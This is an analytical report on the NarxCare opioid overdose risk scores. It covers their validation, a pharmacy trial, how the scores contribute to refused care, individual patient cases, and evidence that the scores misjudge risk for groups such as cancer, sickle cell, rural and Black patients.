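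Dunham and colleagues then adapted the index to active-duty personnel, keeping 6 of its 17 items, and chose a new cutoff. This version found 53 of the 95 overdoses, but the c-statistic rose only to 0.78, so almost all of the improvement came from the new cutoff. That cutoff probably also produced more false alarms, and the new version may do less well on people whose records the researchers didn't use to build it.

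### The ORS before knee surgery

Some researchers have used the ORS itself to predict outcomes other than overdose. In *Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications and Health Care Use*, Emara, Santana and colleagues (2021) looked up the scores of 4,326 people who had a knee replaced at Cleveland Clinic hospitals between November 2018 and March 2020. They compared patients in each band of scores with patients who scored zero, adjusting for age, sex, race, weight, smoking and other illnesses.

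| ORS at admission | Odds ratio, stay over two days | Odds ratio, readmission within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100–199 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 200–299 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 300–399 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 400–499 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 500 or more | 3.7 | 4.4 |

Patients who scored below 300 did about as well on these two outcomes as patients who scored zero, but the odds rose steadily above 300. When the researchers matched patients above and below 300 on the same characteristics, 11.5% of the higher-scoring group returned to the hospital within 90 days, compared with 5.7% of the lower-scoring group.

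The score gives some information about how patients will recover. But people who take a lot of painkillers before a knee replacement may be in worse pain or have worse knees, and Emara and colleagues didn't adjust for either. They suggest that surgeons could use the score to counsel patients to change their drug use and so avoid complications. This would help only if the drugs cause the complications, which this kind of comparison can't establish.

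It is also unclear which version of the score they used. The calculation they describe includes stimulants and overlapping prescriptions, which are not in version 1 of the ORS.

McElfresh and colleagues mention other studies that link the ORS to outcomes unrelated to opioids, but they don't count these as tests of its intended use. Such a link may help a surgeon plan a hospital stay, but a pharmacist filling an oxycodone prescription can't use it to judge the patient's risk of an overdose.

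### Whether seeing a score helps patients

A score can rank patients accurately and still do harm if doctors respond to it badly. In their call for better validation, McElfresh and colleagues therefore separate technical validation, which tests whether the predictions are accurate, from clinical validation, which tests whether using the tool has the intended effect on patients and clinicians. Clinical validation usually requires a trial or a pilot study. For NarxCare, they suggest measuring overdoses, deaths, naloxone use, prescriptions and referrals, and checking whether clinicians follow the manufacturer's instructions.

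McElfresh and colleagues found three public studies of the ORS's technical performance, all with small groups of patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. These suggested that the score was somewhat predictive of opioid-related outcomes and about as good as simple lists of "red flags". Even this may overstate the evidence, since one of the three is probably the pharmacy survey by Cochran and colleagues, which tested the narcotic score rather than the ORS. McElfresh and colleagues found no clinical studies, and wrote in 2023 that the ORS had "never been clinically evaluated".

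Several of them worked for the Veterans Health Administration, whose STORM they present as the better example. That gives them a stake in the comparison, but they also criticize STORM for relying on old data. The basic contrast is also documented, since the agency has tested STORM in a randomized trial.

We found no independent test of the ORS against actual overdoses from 2025 or 2026. We also found no completed study of whether showing NarxCare to doctors or pharmacists changes their patients' outcomes.

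One trial comes fairly close to an independent test. In their 2024 protocol, Cochran and colleagues planned to randomly assign 80 Ohio pharmacies, 40 to a new tool and 40 to usual practice, and to include about 6,600 patients. The tool alerts the pharmacist when a patient due to pick up an opioid has a moderate or high narcotic score. The pharmacist then asks the patient the ASSIST's questions about prescription opioids. Patients whose answers indicate low risk are asked about pain and, if they need it, given information about treatments other than opioids. Those at moderate risk get a short conversation about safer use and a referral for naloxone. For those at high risk, the pharmacist also phones the patient's primary care provider to discuss treatment.

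This is a much better use of a score than refusing a prescription, because the trial uses the score as a first filter and checks the result with the patient before anything else happens. The protocol also states that the aim is not to take away patients' access to opioids. But the trial can't show whether pharmacists should see NarxCare scores at all, because pharmacists in the comparison group must still review the PDMP before a first prescription. It compares a structured response with ordinary practice.

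The trial began in January 2025, and the researchers expected to finish it in May 2026, according to Syfrah (2023). The CTN Dissemination Library's *CTN-0138* describes the plan but lists no results.

The trial's main outcome is the narcotic score itself. A patient counts as a success if the score falls from high to moderate or low, or from moderate to low, by 180 days after the last conversation with the pharmacist. The score can fall because a patient no longer needs several prescribers, but it also falls when a patient loses a prescription and buys fentanyl instead.

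Fatal overdose is a secondary outcome, but the trial is too small to measure it well. If one patient in 1,000 died of an overdose each year, about three of the 6,600 would die in six months. Even at five times that rate, there would be only 16 or 17 deaths, split between the two groups of pharmacies. The planned outcomes also include high doses, multiple providers, overlapping sedatives and the number of patients who start buprenorphine, but not pain or the number of patients who leave the pharmacy without their medication.

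## How a score leads to refused care, and what follows for the patient

No trial of NarxCare has been completed, so the evidence about refused care comes from the company's guidance, patients' accounts, surveys, and studies of people who lost their opioids for any reason. This evidence gives good reason to think that some clinicians turn patients away because of a score, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

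### Where the score appears

A doctor may know a patient's Narx Score before hearing what is wrong, because Bamboo Health intends the scores to appear in the patient's record automatically. According to its 2023 overview, many record systems put them in the header or beside the vital signs, and the company encourages clinicians to look at them early in the visit. *Explain these Narx Scores* (2019), a two-page Appriss Health guide on the website of Michigan's PDMP, recommends that the system request an updated score as soon as the patient arrives.

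A Narx Score ranks two years of a patient's pharmacy transactions against other people's, but its position next to the vital signs makes it look like a measurement of the patient's body, such as a blood pressure reading taken a few minutes ago. Bamboo Health itself compares the score to blood pressure to explain that no single Narx Score is normal for everyone. A doctor who doubts a blood pressure reading can take it again, but to check a surprising score, the doctor has to read the prescriptions behind it.

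Hospitals also collect scores during routine care. *Preoperative NarxCare overdose risk scores greater than 100*, a study of hip replacements, describes software that queries the PDMP at every encounter. The study took each patient's score at admission from the medical record.

NarxCare often shows other warnings near the scores. By default, a warning appears when a patient has had more than five prescribers of controlled drugs in any 365 days, has used more than four pharmacies in any 90 days, or has averaged more than 40 MME over two years and exceeded 100 MME at some point. According to *Explain these Additional Risk Indicators*, a guide on North Dakota's PDMP website, having all three is roughly equivalent to a narcotic score of 650 as a predictor of overdose death.

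The three indicators shown with the narcotic score use the same data on prescribers, pharmacies and doses as the score itself. Suppose each of these four warnings, on its own, would triple the estimated odds of an overdose. If the four were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. If they all reflect the same prescriptions, the multiplier is only about 3. A hurried doctor who sees a high score and three indicators can easily think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

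Doctors who skip a compulsory PDMP check can lose their licenses, according to WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021). The law requires them to consult the PDMP but not to follow a score. However, in states that have switched on NarxCare, doctors who check the PDMP will usually see the patient's score.

If the doctor prescribes, the pharmacist checks again. Anson names Walmart, Rite Aid and CVS among the chains that use NarxCare. Pharmacists share legal responsibility for making sure that a prescription for a controlled drug has a legitimate medical purpose, but they often can't see the patient's diagnosis or the doctor's notes. The patient needs both to agree, so if doctors and pharmacists each independently turned away 5% of high-scoring patients, almost 10% would leave without their medication.

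### How guidance turned scores into dose limits

Appriss Health included some cautions in its 2019 guide. The company told clinicians that a worrying score should trigger "a discussion, not a decision", and that Narx Scores are not "abuse scores". It also acknowledged that some patients who score above 650, roughly the top 1%, still have records within a prescriber's expectations.

For that group, the guide suggests responses to particular findings. If several doctors are involved in unsafe prescribing, the clinician might contact them. If several pharmacies are involved, the clinician might consider a program that restricts the patient to one. If prescriptions overlap, the clinician might discuss the concern with the patient and consider a taper.

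The guide doesn't recommend a taper based on the score alone. But overlaps make up a quarter of the narcotic score's weight, so many patients above 650 will also meet the other condition for a taper. The guide also has no step for checking whether the current dose is helping the patient or what might happen without it.

*Helping to Identify Patients at Risk for Opioid Overdose*, a notice to pharmacists in North Carolina, equates an Overdose Risk Score (ORS) of 450 to 650 with a daily dose of more than 50 to 90 morphine milligram equivalents (MME), and an ORS of 650 or above with more than 90 MME. The ORS can't be converted to a dose this way, because version 1 also counts pharmacies and prescribers, and version 2 has no input for total dose. Two patients on the same dose can therefore have very different scores.

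The CDC's 2016 guideline gave 50 and 90 MME a day as warning levels, and some insurers and pharmacies treated them as limits. A pharmacist who trusted the notice might conclude from an ORS of 700 that a patient was over the limit, even if the prescription being filled was for 40 MME a day. The notice itself recommends a harmless response, making sure that patients at greater risk have naloxone.

### Fear of investigation

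A doctor can refuse a patient with a high score without believing the score. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes Lesly Pompy, a Michigan pain and addiction specialist whose office local and federal agents raided in 2016 because of his prescribing patterns. He lost his license a year later, and in 2018 prosecutors charged him with illegally distributing opioids and with health care fraud. A jury acquitted him of all charges, but he was still trying to get his license back when KFF Health News spoke to him.

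Pompy believes data systems played a part in the case, though the article doesn't confirm this. Companies do sell software that flags prescribers for questionable behavior. One is Qlarant, a Maryland firm that works with federal and state enforcement agencies. Its chief technology officer told KFF Health News that its algorithms had not been independently peer-reviewed. Bobby Mukkamala of the American Medical Association said unreviewed algorithms had led to doctors losing their prescribing privileges without due process, often harming patients in pain.

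Buonora and colleagues describe "a tenor of fear" among clinicians. In 2022, the Supreme Court made it harder to convict doctors who believe they are prescribing properly (*Ruan v. United States*), but Buonora and colleagues report that many clinicians have still abruptly cut or stopped opioid prescriptions. Bamboo Health says that NarxCare isn't intended for law enforcement, but that each state decides who can see its PDMP data.

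Even a doctor who considers the score worthless has a reason to act on it, because the doctor is more likely to be blamed for prescribing than for refusing. If a patient with a score of 700 gets a prescription and dies, an investigator can find the score in the record. Few people will connect a refusal with the patient's death from fentanyl eight months later.

Pharmacy chains are under similar pressure. In October 2026, CVS agreed to pay $315 million to settle allegations that it had filled unnecessary prescriptions and fueled the opioid epidemic (Halleman, 2026, *CVS to pay $315M to settle opioid prescribing allegations*). The company admitted no wrongdoing and strongly disagreed with the claims. Such a settlement gives a chain an obvious incentive to turn away doubtful prescriptions, whatever risk score its software displays.

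Andrew Kolodny, a psychiatrist and prominent critic of opioid prescribing, disputes that fear explains the fall in prescribing. He told UNC Media Hub's *Pain Patients Cry For Help Amid Opioid Crisis* that doctors have become more cautious because they are realizing their profession made a terrible mistake. Both explanations could be true of different doctors, but Kolodny's fits a decision not to start a new patient on opioids better than it fits the sudden dismissal of a patient who has taken them for years.

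### Automation bias and the company's warning

Some clinicians may trust the score too much. This tendency to give a computer's output more weight than it deserves, called automation bias, can lead people to act on a false alarm without looking for evidence against it, or to miss a danger because the computer didn't flag it. Reading a three-digit score takes a second, but checking it against two years of prescriptions may take several minutes of a short appointment.

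Lynn Webster, a pain specialist who has criticized both NarxCare and Epic's opioid risk score, told Anson that a proprietary label in a patient's chart "can take on a false authority". He also warned that a low score can falsely reassure the clinician. In the test of Epic's score, more than nine in ten overdoses and new diagnoses of opioid use disorder (OUD) occurred in patients the score had not flagged.

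Clinicians can correct for a score's weaknesses only if they know what it represents. CSAM (2022), California's society of addiction doctors, complained to the state's justice department that marketing for NarxCare left it unclear whether the product was meant to identify overdoses or opioid use disorder. A score can also become outdated. Sivaraman (2025), in *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, examined how people might work with an overdose algorithm built on data from Pennsylvania's prescription drug monitoring program. It was trained when prescription opioids were a main driver of overdose deaths, and users who don't know that may not realize they should give its scores less weight.

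The remedy depends on why a doctor refuses care. Training might help a doctor who overrates the score, but not one who already distrusts it and fears being investigated.

Bamboo Health's main safeguard is its warning against using NarxCare as the "sole justification" for providing or refusing medication. The warning is correct, but almost any refusal can comply with it. Suppose a doctor sees a high score, opens the record, finds that the patient has used six pharmacies and refuses the prescription. The doctor can cite both the score and the pharmacies as reasons, even though the number of pharmacies helped raise the score.

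According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Fact Sheet* (2023), the ORS is also not intended for "time-critical decision-making". If clinicians followed this restriction, they would not use the ORS for many decisions in emergency departments and some at the pharmacy counter, such as whether to fill a prescription for a patient who will otherwise be in withdrawal by the next day.

### What happened to particular patients

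The best-documented case is that of Kathryn, a 32-year-old graduate student in Michigan whom WIRED identified only by her middle name. She had endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the uterus grows elsewhere and causes severe pain. In July 2020, a hospital admitted her and gave her intravenous opioids. On the fourth day, she said, a staff member told her that the opioids would stop, mentioned that some scores in her chart were high, and said she needed help that was "not pain-related". The hospital discharged her while she was still in pain.

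About two weeks later, Kathryn's gynecologist sent a letter dropping her as a patient. The reason given in the letter, as quoted by WIRED, was "a report from the NarxCare database". A written reason is much stronger evidence than a remembered conversation. But a NarxCare report includes the patient's prescriptions as well as the scores, so it's unclear from the letter which of them the gynecologist acted on. WIRED doesn't give Kathryn's scores or any response from the hospital or the gynecologist.

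Kathryn eventually concluded that her two elderly rescue dogs' prescriptions were to blame. Their vets had prescribed opioids, benzodiazepines and barbiturates, some at high doses, and pharmacies record such prescriptions under the owner's name. The company told WIRED that pets' prescriptions "very rarely" raise a score much. Kathryn also took a benzodiazepine for post-traumatic stress disorder, and combining that with an opioid carries an overdose risk that a doctor could have noticed without any score. If the dogs' prescriptions were the cause, a doctor could have spotted that several prescribers were vets by opening the list of prescriptions, but not from the score alone.

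Elizabeth Amirault's account links the score to the refusal more directly. In August 2022, while waiting at a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, for a scan before a hip replacement, she told a nurse practitioner that she was in severe pain. She recalls him answering, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics."

If he said that, he was doing what the company tells clinicians not to do. But the account is hers alone, and KFF Health News doesn't report her score or a reply from the hospital. Amirault had several painful conditions and says she had seen many doctors and had a lot of surgery, so her prescription history might have led to the same answer even without a score. Clinicians had refused her the opioid Percocet before without mentioning a score.

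Ryan Ward, a recovery advocate in Florida, had taken buprenorphine for years when his pharmacy stopped carrying it in 2018. He told WIRED that a Walmart, two CVS stores and three Walgreens all refused to fill his prescription. At a Publix, he explained his situation and showed the pharmacist his LinkedIn page. She looked him up, found a very high Overdose Risk Score and filled the prescription anyway.

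Ward's case shows how much a patient's care depends on the person reading the score. The Publix pharmacist's discovery is good evidence that Ward's ORS was high, but it is an inference that the other six pharmacies turned him away because of it. They may instead have had a policy against new buprenorphine patients. WIRED reports that other pharmacies were still turning him away three years later.

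A patient named Adams told UNC Media Hub that her doctor said he couldn't prescribe pain medication because NarxCare had identified her as at high risk of an overdose.

Patients are also refused care when no score is involved, so turning off NarxCare would not prevent every refusal. A doctor writing on Doximity, a professional network for physicians, describes a pharmacist who checked the PDMP and refused to ever give a patient buprenorphine. The record showed prescriptions from three other clinicians two to three months earlier. Beverly Schechtman, now a patient advocate, told WIRED that a hospital doctor refused her intravenous pain relief in 2017 after she disclosed that she had been sexually abused as a child. Webster has heard of similar refusals based on the Opioid Risk Tool, a short questionnaire he designed to identify patients who needed closer observation.

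### How many patients lose care

We found no count of refusals caused by a score. Buonora and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear exactly how clinicians use Narx Scores. They also cited a study of PDMP users in Massachusetts whose title begins "Nobody knows how you're supposed to interpret it".

Surveys do show that patients who take opioids have trouble getting care:

- About 43% of US clinics refuse new patients who need opioids, according to research that WIRED cites.
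- In a survey of patients whose providers had checked a PDMP, at least half reported humiliation, and 43% reported cuts in prescribing that increased their pain and reduced their quality of life. WIRED reports this one too.
- Pain News Network's *Physicians and Pharmacists Fear the DEA. Should Patients Sympathize?* describes a survey by the site in which one in five patients couldn't find a doctor to treat their pain and 12% said a doctor had abandoned or discharged them. People who answer a pain site's survey are probably more likely than others to have had such trouble.
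- After a survey of more than 1,000 primary care physicians, University of Michigan researchers concluded that patients with chronic pain may find it harder to get a doctor if they use opioids or cannabis, according to Malcom, in *Primary care physicians are hesitant to accept chronic pain patients using opioids*.

Doctors who treat severe pain told researchers that they often run into obstacles when they prescribe opioids (HealthDay, *Opioids Tough To Prescribe For Legitimate Patients, Doctors Say*, 2025). In June 2026, doctors and advocates blamed government rules for leaving some chronic pain patients without relief (Olinger, *Pain patients caught in the crossfire of US opioid policies, experts say*, 2026).

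These figures and reports all concern access to opioids in general. A clinic that turns away a patient with a score of 700 may be reacting to the score, the prescriptions, a dosing guideline, an insurer's limit or a rule set by its own management. To isolate the score's effect, researchers would have to compare patients with the same prescription records, some whose doctors saw a score and some whose doctors didn't. Such a comparison might be possible in states that buy Bamboo Health's database platform without NarxCare.

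The closest thing to a measurement comes from the company's manager of data science, Kristine Whalen. In a webinar that WIRED describes, she reported that introducing NarxCare had sped up the decline in opioid prescribing in six states by about 10%. If prescribing had been falling by a hypothetical 5% a year, it would then have fallen by about 5.5% a year.

The extra decline of half a percentage point could be concentrated in a few people. If high-scoring patients received 5% of all opioids and accounted for all of the extra decline, they would have lost a tenth of their supply. The comparison with earlier years is weak evidence either way, because new laws and guidelines were also changing how doctors prescribed. When asked about effects on patients' lives, Whalen said the company was looking for data to measure them.

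The company also told WIRED that buprenorphine prescriptions had increased in areas that use NarxCare. The software may not be responsible for this improvement, because Bamboo Health also attributes a rise in medication for opioid use disorder (MOUD) to wider acceptance of these medications in those years. That acceptance would have increased prescriptions with or without NarxCare.

### What happens when opioids stop

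A dependent patient whose opioid stops suddenly usually goes into withdrawal within a day or two, and any pain the drug was controlling comes back. Tolerance fades over the following weeks, so someone who returns to the old dose, or buys a pill of unknown strength, can die from an amount that would once have been safe. According to KFF Health News, research shows that rapid dose changes can also increase the risk of depression, anxiety and suicide.

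WIRED cites research linking ending long-term opioid prescriptions without effective alternative care to nearly three times the risk of overdose death. The article doesn't describe the study's methods. Buonora and colleagues also cite studies that link forced tapers and abandonment by a doctor to overdose, and an observational study of overdose and suicide deaths among veterans who stopped opioids.

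In an observational study, researchers compare patients whose doctors chose to stop the drug with patients whose doctors chose to continue it. Doctors often stop an opioid because they see signs of misuse, and misuse is itself dangerous. Suppose that 2% of patients who misuse opioids die of an overdose within a year, compared with 0.2% of other patients, and that stopping the drug has no effect on either group. If half of the patients who lose their prescriptions were misusing them, but only a tenth of those who keep them, the death rates would be:

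- Stopped: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 0.2% = 1.1%
- Continued: 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.38%

In this invented example, the patients who lost their prescriptions would die at 2.9 times the rate of the others, even though losing the prescriptions did no harm. The example is fairly extreme, since it assumes that misuse multiplies the risk of death by ten and is five times as common among the patients who were cut off. Researchers can also adjust for recorded misuse, but Psychiatric News reported that many clinicians who recognize misuse don't document it, so some of the difference would remain.

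Bias can also make stopping opioids look safer than it is. Some patients ask for a taper because their pain has improved, and they may do well. Researchers who group them with patients who lost their medication against their will would underestimate the danger of a forced taper.

The economist Angela Kilby avoided much of this problem by comparing insurance claims from 38 states that introduced PDMPs at different times between 2004 and 2014. She examined what happened to patients as doctors prescribed less. She expected health and productivity to improve, but told WIRED that she found higher medical spending, more pain among hospitalized patients and more missed workdays. A doctor's suspicions about a particular patient can't explain these results, because patients' access changed with where and when they lived rather than how they behaved. States that adopted a PDMP early may still have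 differed in other ways.

Kilby later built a model to approximate the ORS, using insurance records to predict diagnoses of OUD. Among patients with the top 1% of risk scores, only 11% had the diagnosis. She also found no correlation between patients' scores and how much refusing them opioids would reduce their chance of developing OUD. If the ORS has the same weakness, a doctor who uses it to choose whom to refuse will prevent no more addiction than one who refuses the same number of patients at random. Her model used different data and a different outcome from the ORS, so her findings don't show that the ORS has this weakness, but they are a reason to test it in the same way.

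None of this evidence separates patients who lost access to opioids because of a score from those who lost it for other reasons. The effect of a refusal caused by a score could be smaller if the patient quickly finds another doctor, or larger if the next doctor sees the same score.

The evidence is stronger for patients taking buprenorphine for addiction. WIRED describes it as one of only two drugs proven to cut the death rate from opioid use disorder by half or more. A pharmacist who turns away a patient like Ward because of a high overdose risk score is therefore likely to increase the risk the score is meant to indicate.

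### How a refusal can raise the next score

When a patient who has been refused care goes to other prescribers, each new one can raise the score that the next doctor sees. *FairSense* (2025), a study of how software can become less fair over time, simulates this kind of loop, with opioid risk scoring as one of its examples. It assumes that patients with higher scores make more hospital visits, which then affect their later scores. The simulation cannot show whether real patients behave that way.

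The loop depends on filled prescriptions, because NarxCare doesn't count hospital visits and the PDMP doesn't record refusals. The six pharmacies that turned Ward away would not have added anything to his score.

The hypothetical woman who takes 80 MME a day from one doctor and one pharmacy has a narcotic score of about 371. Suppose her doctor stops treating her, and she gets the same dose through short prescriptions until her record shows six prescribers and six pharmacies in two months. With the manual's example values, her prescriber average rises from 11 to 54 and her pharmacy average from 16 to 72. Her sum is then 54 + 72 + (3 × 90) = 396, which gives a score of about 495, even without any overlapping prescriptions. The next doctor sees a score more than 120 points higher, although she is taking no more opioid than before.

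### Evidence that monitoring prevents harm

A PDMP check can protect patients by alerting a doctor to a sedative that another doctor has prescribed or, in some states, to a past overdose. According to *Explain these Additional Risk Indicators*, between 8% and 17% of people who have had one overdose have another, depending on how much opioid they continue to use. The guide's first suggestion for these patients is naloxone.

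Avilova (2021) studied US counties after prescribers gained access to a PDMP. Patients can avoid monitoring by crossing into a state without a database, so she analyzed counties where this was easy separately from those where it was difficult. Opioid volume and deaths from prescription opioids fell in the counties where crossing was difficult, and she found a similar effect where it was easy.

Monitoring may also protect young people. Recovery Research Institute's *Prescription drug monitoring programs reduce opioid prescriptions and overdose for adolescents* summarizes a study of insurance claims from 2008 to 2019 for more than 9.3 million people aged 13 to 25. The researchers linked PDMPs to fewer opioid prescriptions and fewer overdoses. They could count only overdoses that led to an insurance claim, and they couldn't tell which involved fentanyl.

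By contrast, Patient Care Online's *Study* (2022) reports that state laws intended to curb opioid prescribing made no difference to prescribing patterns among commercially insured adults, including those with chronic pain not caused by cancer. If so, these laws can't have prevented many overdoses in that group or cut many of its patients off opioids.

Some of the conflict may come from which outcomes and patients researchers choose to study. A fall in deaths from prescription opioids can coincide with a rise in deaths from illicit ones. WIRED notes that the amount of opioids prescribed in the United States fell by 60% between 2011 and 2020, while the overdose death rate at least doubled. Cutting prescriptions wasn't enough to bring deaths down, but because fentanyl spread during the same years, the national totals can't show that the cuts caused the increase.

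Few people aged 13 to 25 have taken opioids for years, so monitoring probably helps them mainly by preventing a first prescription or a dangerous combination. A real benefit found in a study of young people therefore doesn't show that it is safe to cut off opioids for a 55-year-old who has taken the same dose for a decade.

The database can provide the benefits in these studies without a score, because a doctor can find a second prescriber or a dangerous sedative by reading the list of prescriptions. None of the studies tests whether adding a score prevents further harm. The CDC advises clinicians to consult PDMP data before prescribing opioids for pain, but it also warns that practices have dismissed patients because of what the data showed, according to KFF Health News.

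## Which patients are wrongly scored as high risk

A high score can be correct even if the patient never overdoses, because most people at higher risk never do. Comparing groups of patients can reveal errors. If patients with cancer overdose less often than other patients with the same score, the score overstates their risk. Bamboo Health doesn't present the Narx Scores as predictions, but the same test applies whenever a clinician treats them as a measure of risk.

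### How a score can err unequally without using race

Suppose that 10,000 patients have identical PDMP records, each showing six prescribers, and that 2,000 of them have cancer. The numbers are invented.

| | Patients | Overdose deaths in a year | Actual risk | Risk according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cancer | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Without cancer | 8,000 | 56 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
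| Total | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The model's average predicted risk is correct for the 10,000 patients as a whole, but for those with cancer it is three times the actual risk. More prescription records wouldn't fix this, because the database contains no diagnoses. In general, if patients in two groups have the same prescription record but different risks of overdose, a model that uses only the record can't estimate both risks correctly. The groups could also be defined by race, disability or insurance.

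*Bias in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, by Park, Singh and colleagues, cites Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), who showed that a commercial algorithm was racially biased. Health systems used it to choose patients for a program that gave extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's future care, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed, and didn't use race. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the score that qualified patients for the program automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Correcting the bias would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

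Like the commercial algorithm, the Narx Scores rank patients by the care they have received, in this case controlled drugs. But a high score on the commercial algorithm brought extra help, while a high opioid score can lead a clinician to refuse a prescription. Undertreatment could therefore have the opposite effect here, by lowering a patient's score and making a refusal less likely.

Doctors undertreat Black patients' pain. In *Dosing Discrimination* (2022), the law professor Jennifer Oliva cites a study in which 57% of Black patients received pain relief in an emergency department, compared with 74% of White patients with similar recorded complaints. In another, 12.2% of Black children with appendicitis received opioids, compared with 33.9% of White children. Smaller doses would lower a patient's narcotic score, but being refused opioids can raise it if the patient then goes to more prescribers.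 Oliva expects NarxCare to worsen existing disparities, but she doesn't measure which effect is larger.

A score that is too low can also be dangerous. Oliva notes that in 2020 the overdose death rate among Black Americans overtook the rate among White Americans for the first time since the 1990s. A score built on prescriptions may miss people who rarely receive any. Researchers at Rush University Medical Center found that software for detecting opioid misuse in medical notes missed 32% of the Black patients who misused opioids and 17% of the White patients who did, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Machine Learning, Natural Language Processing Addresses Bias*.

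### What happened to veterans with similar scores

The most direct measurement of racial bias in an opioid score is of STORM, the veterans' model. STORM uses gender and age but not race or ethnicity, according to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*.

The Incidental Economist's *VHA's Risk Prediction Model* summarizes a 2023 study of 84,473 veterans whose risk scores fell between the top 5% and the top 10%. The researchers excluded the top 5% because those veterans could receive an automatic case review, which might have changed their outcomes. Over the next six months, Black veterans were less likely than White veterans with similar scores to have a recorded severe adverse event, such as an overdose. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and medical facility.

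STORM therefore seems to have overstated Black veterans' risk relative to White veterans'. The study used the agency's records, which don't include events treated elsewhere. White veterans are more likely to get care outside the agency, so the true gap may be larger. Black veterans also had lower odds than White veterans of dying from any cause, but among veterans under 65, only Hispanic veterans had significantly lower odds than White veterans.

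Comparing patients with similar scores is more informative than comparing the share of each group that has high scores. *Accuracy and Equity in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2024) gives the example of breast cancer, for which a model should not flag equal shares of men and women because their true risks differ. It makes a similar objection to requiring equal false-positive or false-negative rates across groups.

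### Cancer, sickle cell disease and repeated surgery

For patients with cancer, a narcotic score rises mainly because of the opioid dose, the number of prescribers and the overlap between prescriptions. One study that Buonora and colleagues cite found that 20% of patients who met a common definition of doctor and pharmacy shopping had cancer. The study measured an input to the score and didn't calculate NarxCare scores.

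How much having several prescribers raises a patient's score depends on how the doctors divide the prescribing. With the manual's example values, having six prescribers in every period instead of one adds only about 54 points to the narcotic score. Overlapping prescriptions from different doctors can add much more. If an oncologist prescribes a slow-release opioid and a surgeon prescribes a fast-acting one, every day covered by both prescriptions counts as overlap. At the overlap values in the company's worked example, this adds about 140 points, while a patient who gets both drugs from one doctor gains none.

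Version 2 of the Overdose Risk Score (ORS) doesn't count prescribers, but its high-risk dispensations include fentanyl patches and extended-release morphine, which doctors often prescribe for cancer pain.

*Prescription Monitoring Program Review Among Patients with Cancer Receiving Opioids* reports that abnormal PDMP findings were uncommon at one palliative care clinic, and that reviewing the database identified far fewer patients with worrying behavior than medical charts and urine tests did. A clinic that does most of a patient's prescribing would tend to produce a record with few abnormal findings, so such findings may be more common among patients whose care is spread across several practices.

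Sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that in the United States mainly affects Black people, causes sudden episodes of severe pain. Patients often go to an emergency department, where a different doctor may write the prescription each time. This would raise their prescriber count, and high doses would raise their scores further. Opioids given during a hospital stay wouldn't count, because no pharmacy dispenses them to the patient. Higher scores are therefore plausible, but no published study appears to have measured how NarxCare scores people with the disease.

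Repeated surgery can affect the same inputs, because each surgeon may add a short prescription to whatever the patient already takes. The evidence for this is patients' testimony. For example, a woman in Indiana told KFF Health News that her operations and many doctors had counted against her.

Cochran and colleagues measured the narcotic score itself in a pharmacy survey that excluded patients in treatment for cancer. Buonora and colleagues report that false positives were most common among people with worse pain and among those who were disabled, retired, widowed or on leave from work. Some of these people may have concealed risky drug use. Pendo and Oliva (2024) argue that patients can challenge harm from PDMP algorithms as disability discrimination under existing federal law.

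Angela Kilby's model for predicting opioid use disorder (OUD), part of a study of fairness, tended to flag people who had accumulated many risk factors over a lifetime, even if they had taken opioids for years without reported problems. It tended to give low scores to people with short records, some of whom may have been at greater risk. According to WIRED, her data covered about 7 million people, some 23,000 of whom had OUD. She had to exclude 56% of those with OUD because their addictions began before their first opioid prescription, which left about 10,000 cases. When Kilby flagged the top 5% of patients, fewer than one in twenty had the diagnosis.

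### Rural patients and people with unstable insurance

Oliva argues that NarxCare penalizes rural patients for the distance they travel to a doctor or pharmacy. The company told WIRED that it doesn't use distance, and neither version's published list of inputs includes it. A rural patient who sees a series of temporary doctors could still have a high prescriber count, though having only one pharmacy in town would keep the pharmacy count low. Nobody seems to have measured the overall effect, and the sample Bamboo Health used to train the ORS was overwhelmingly urban.

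People who lose or change insurance may have to change doctors and pharmacies. Oliva lists other innocent reasons for a high count of doctors or pharmacies, such as a military transfer, a doctor's retirement or a pharmacy closing. Using six pharmacies in every period instead of one would add about 70 points to a patient's narcotic score.

Whether the score uses payment method is more disputed. Oliva points out that uninsured patients often have to pay cash, and that insured patients may have to if their insurer refuses to cover a high dose. She cites slides from the company's 2017 webinar that listed cash payment among four factors strongly associated with overdose death. Bamboo Health now says its analytics include neither payment method nor insurance status. Pharmacists may still be suspicious of cash. Kabella and colleagues describe a 2014 training video in which the pharmacy boards' association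 and an opioid industry group presented cash payment as a warning sign.

Two analyses of California's PDMP looked for links between common risk-score inputs and patients' neighborhoods. Wang, Snell and colleagues, in *Examining Bias in the Narxcare Score* (2024), found that patients with three or more prescribers were more common in areas with more renters and more residents who were older, poorer, less educated or disabled. Overlapping prescriptions followed a similar pattern. *Measurement Bias in Machine Learning-Enhanced Opioid Risk Scoring Systems* also found that common inputs might disadvantage older people, Medicare patients and areas with high disability and unemployment.

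The racial results are less consistent. Both analyses list White, Native American and Pacific Islander populations among those at a disadvantage, but only the first includes Hispanic people and only the second includes Black people. Neighborhood averages can also mislead, because the patients who see several doctors in a poor area may not be poor themselves. More importantly, neither analysis compares the inputs with later overdoses. If patients with more prescribers overdose more often, their higher scores may be justified.

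### People on MOUD

The company itself has documented that a history of medication for opioid use disorder (MOUD) has the largest weight in version 2 of the ORS. Nobody has published whether patients on MOUD overdose less often than other patients with the same score.

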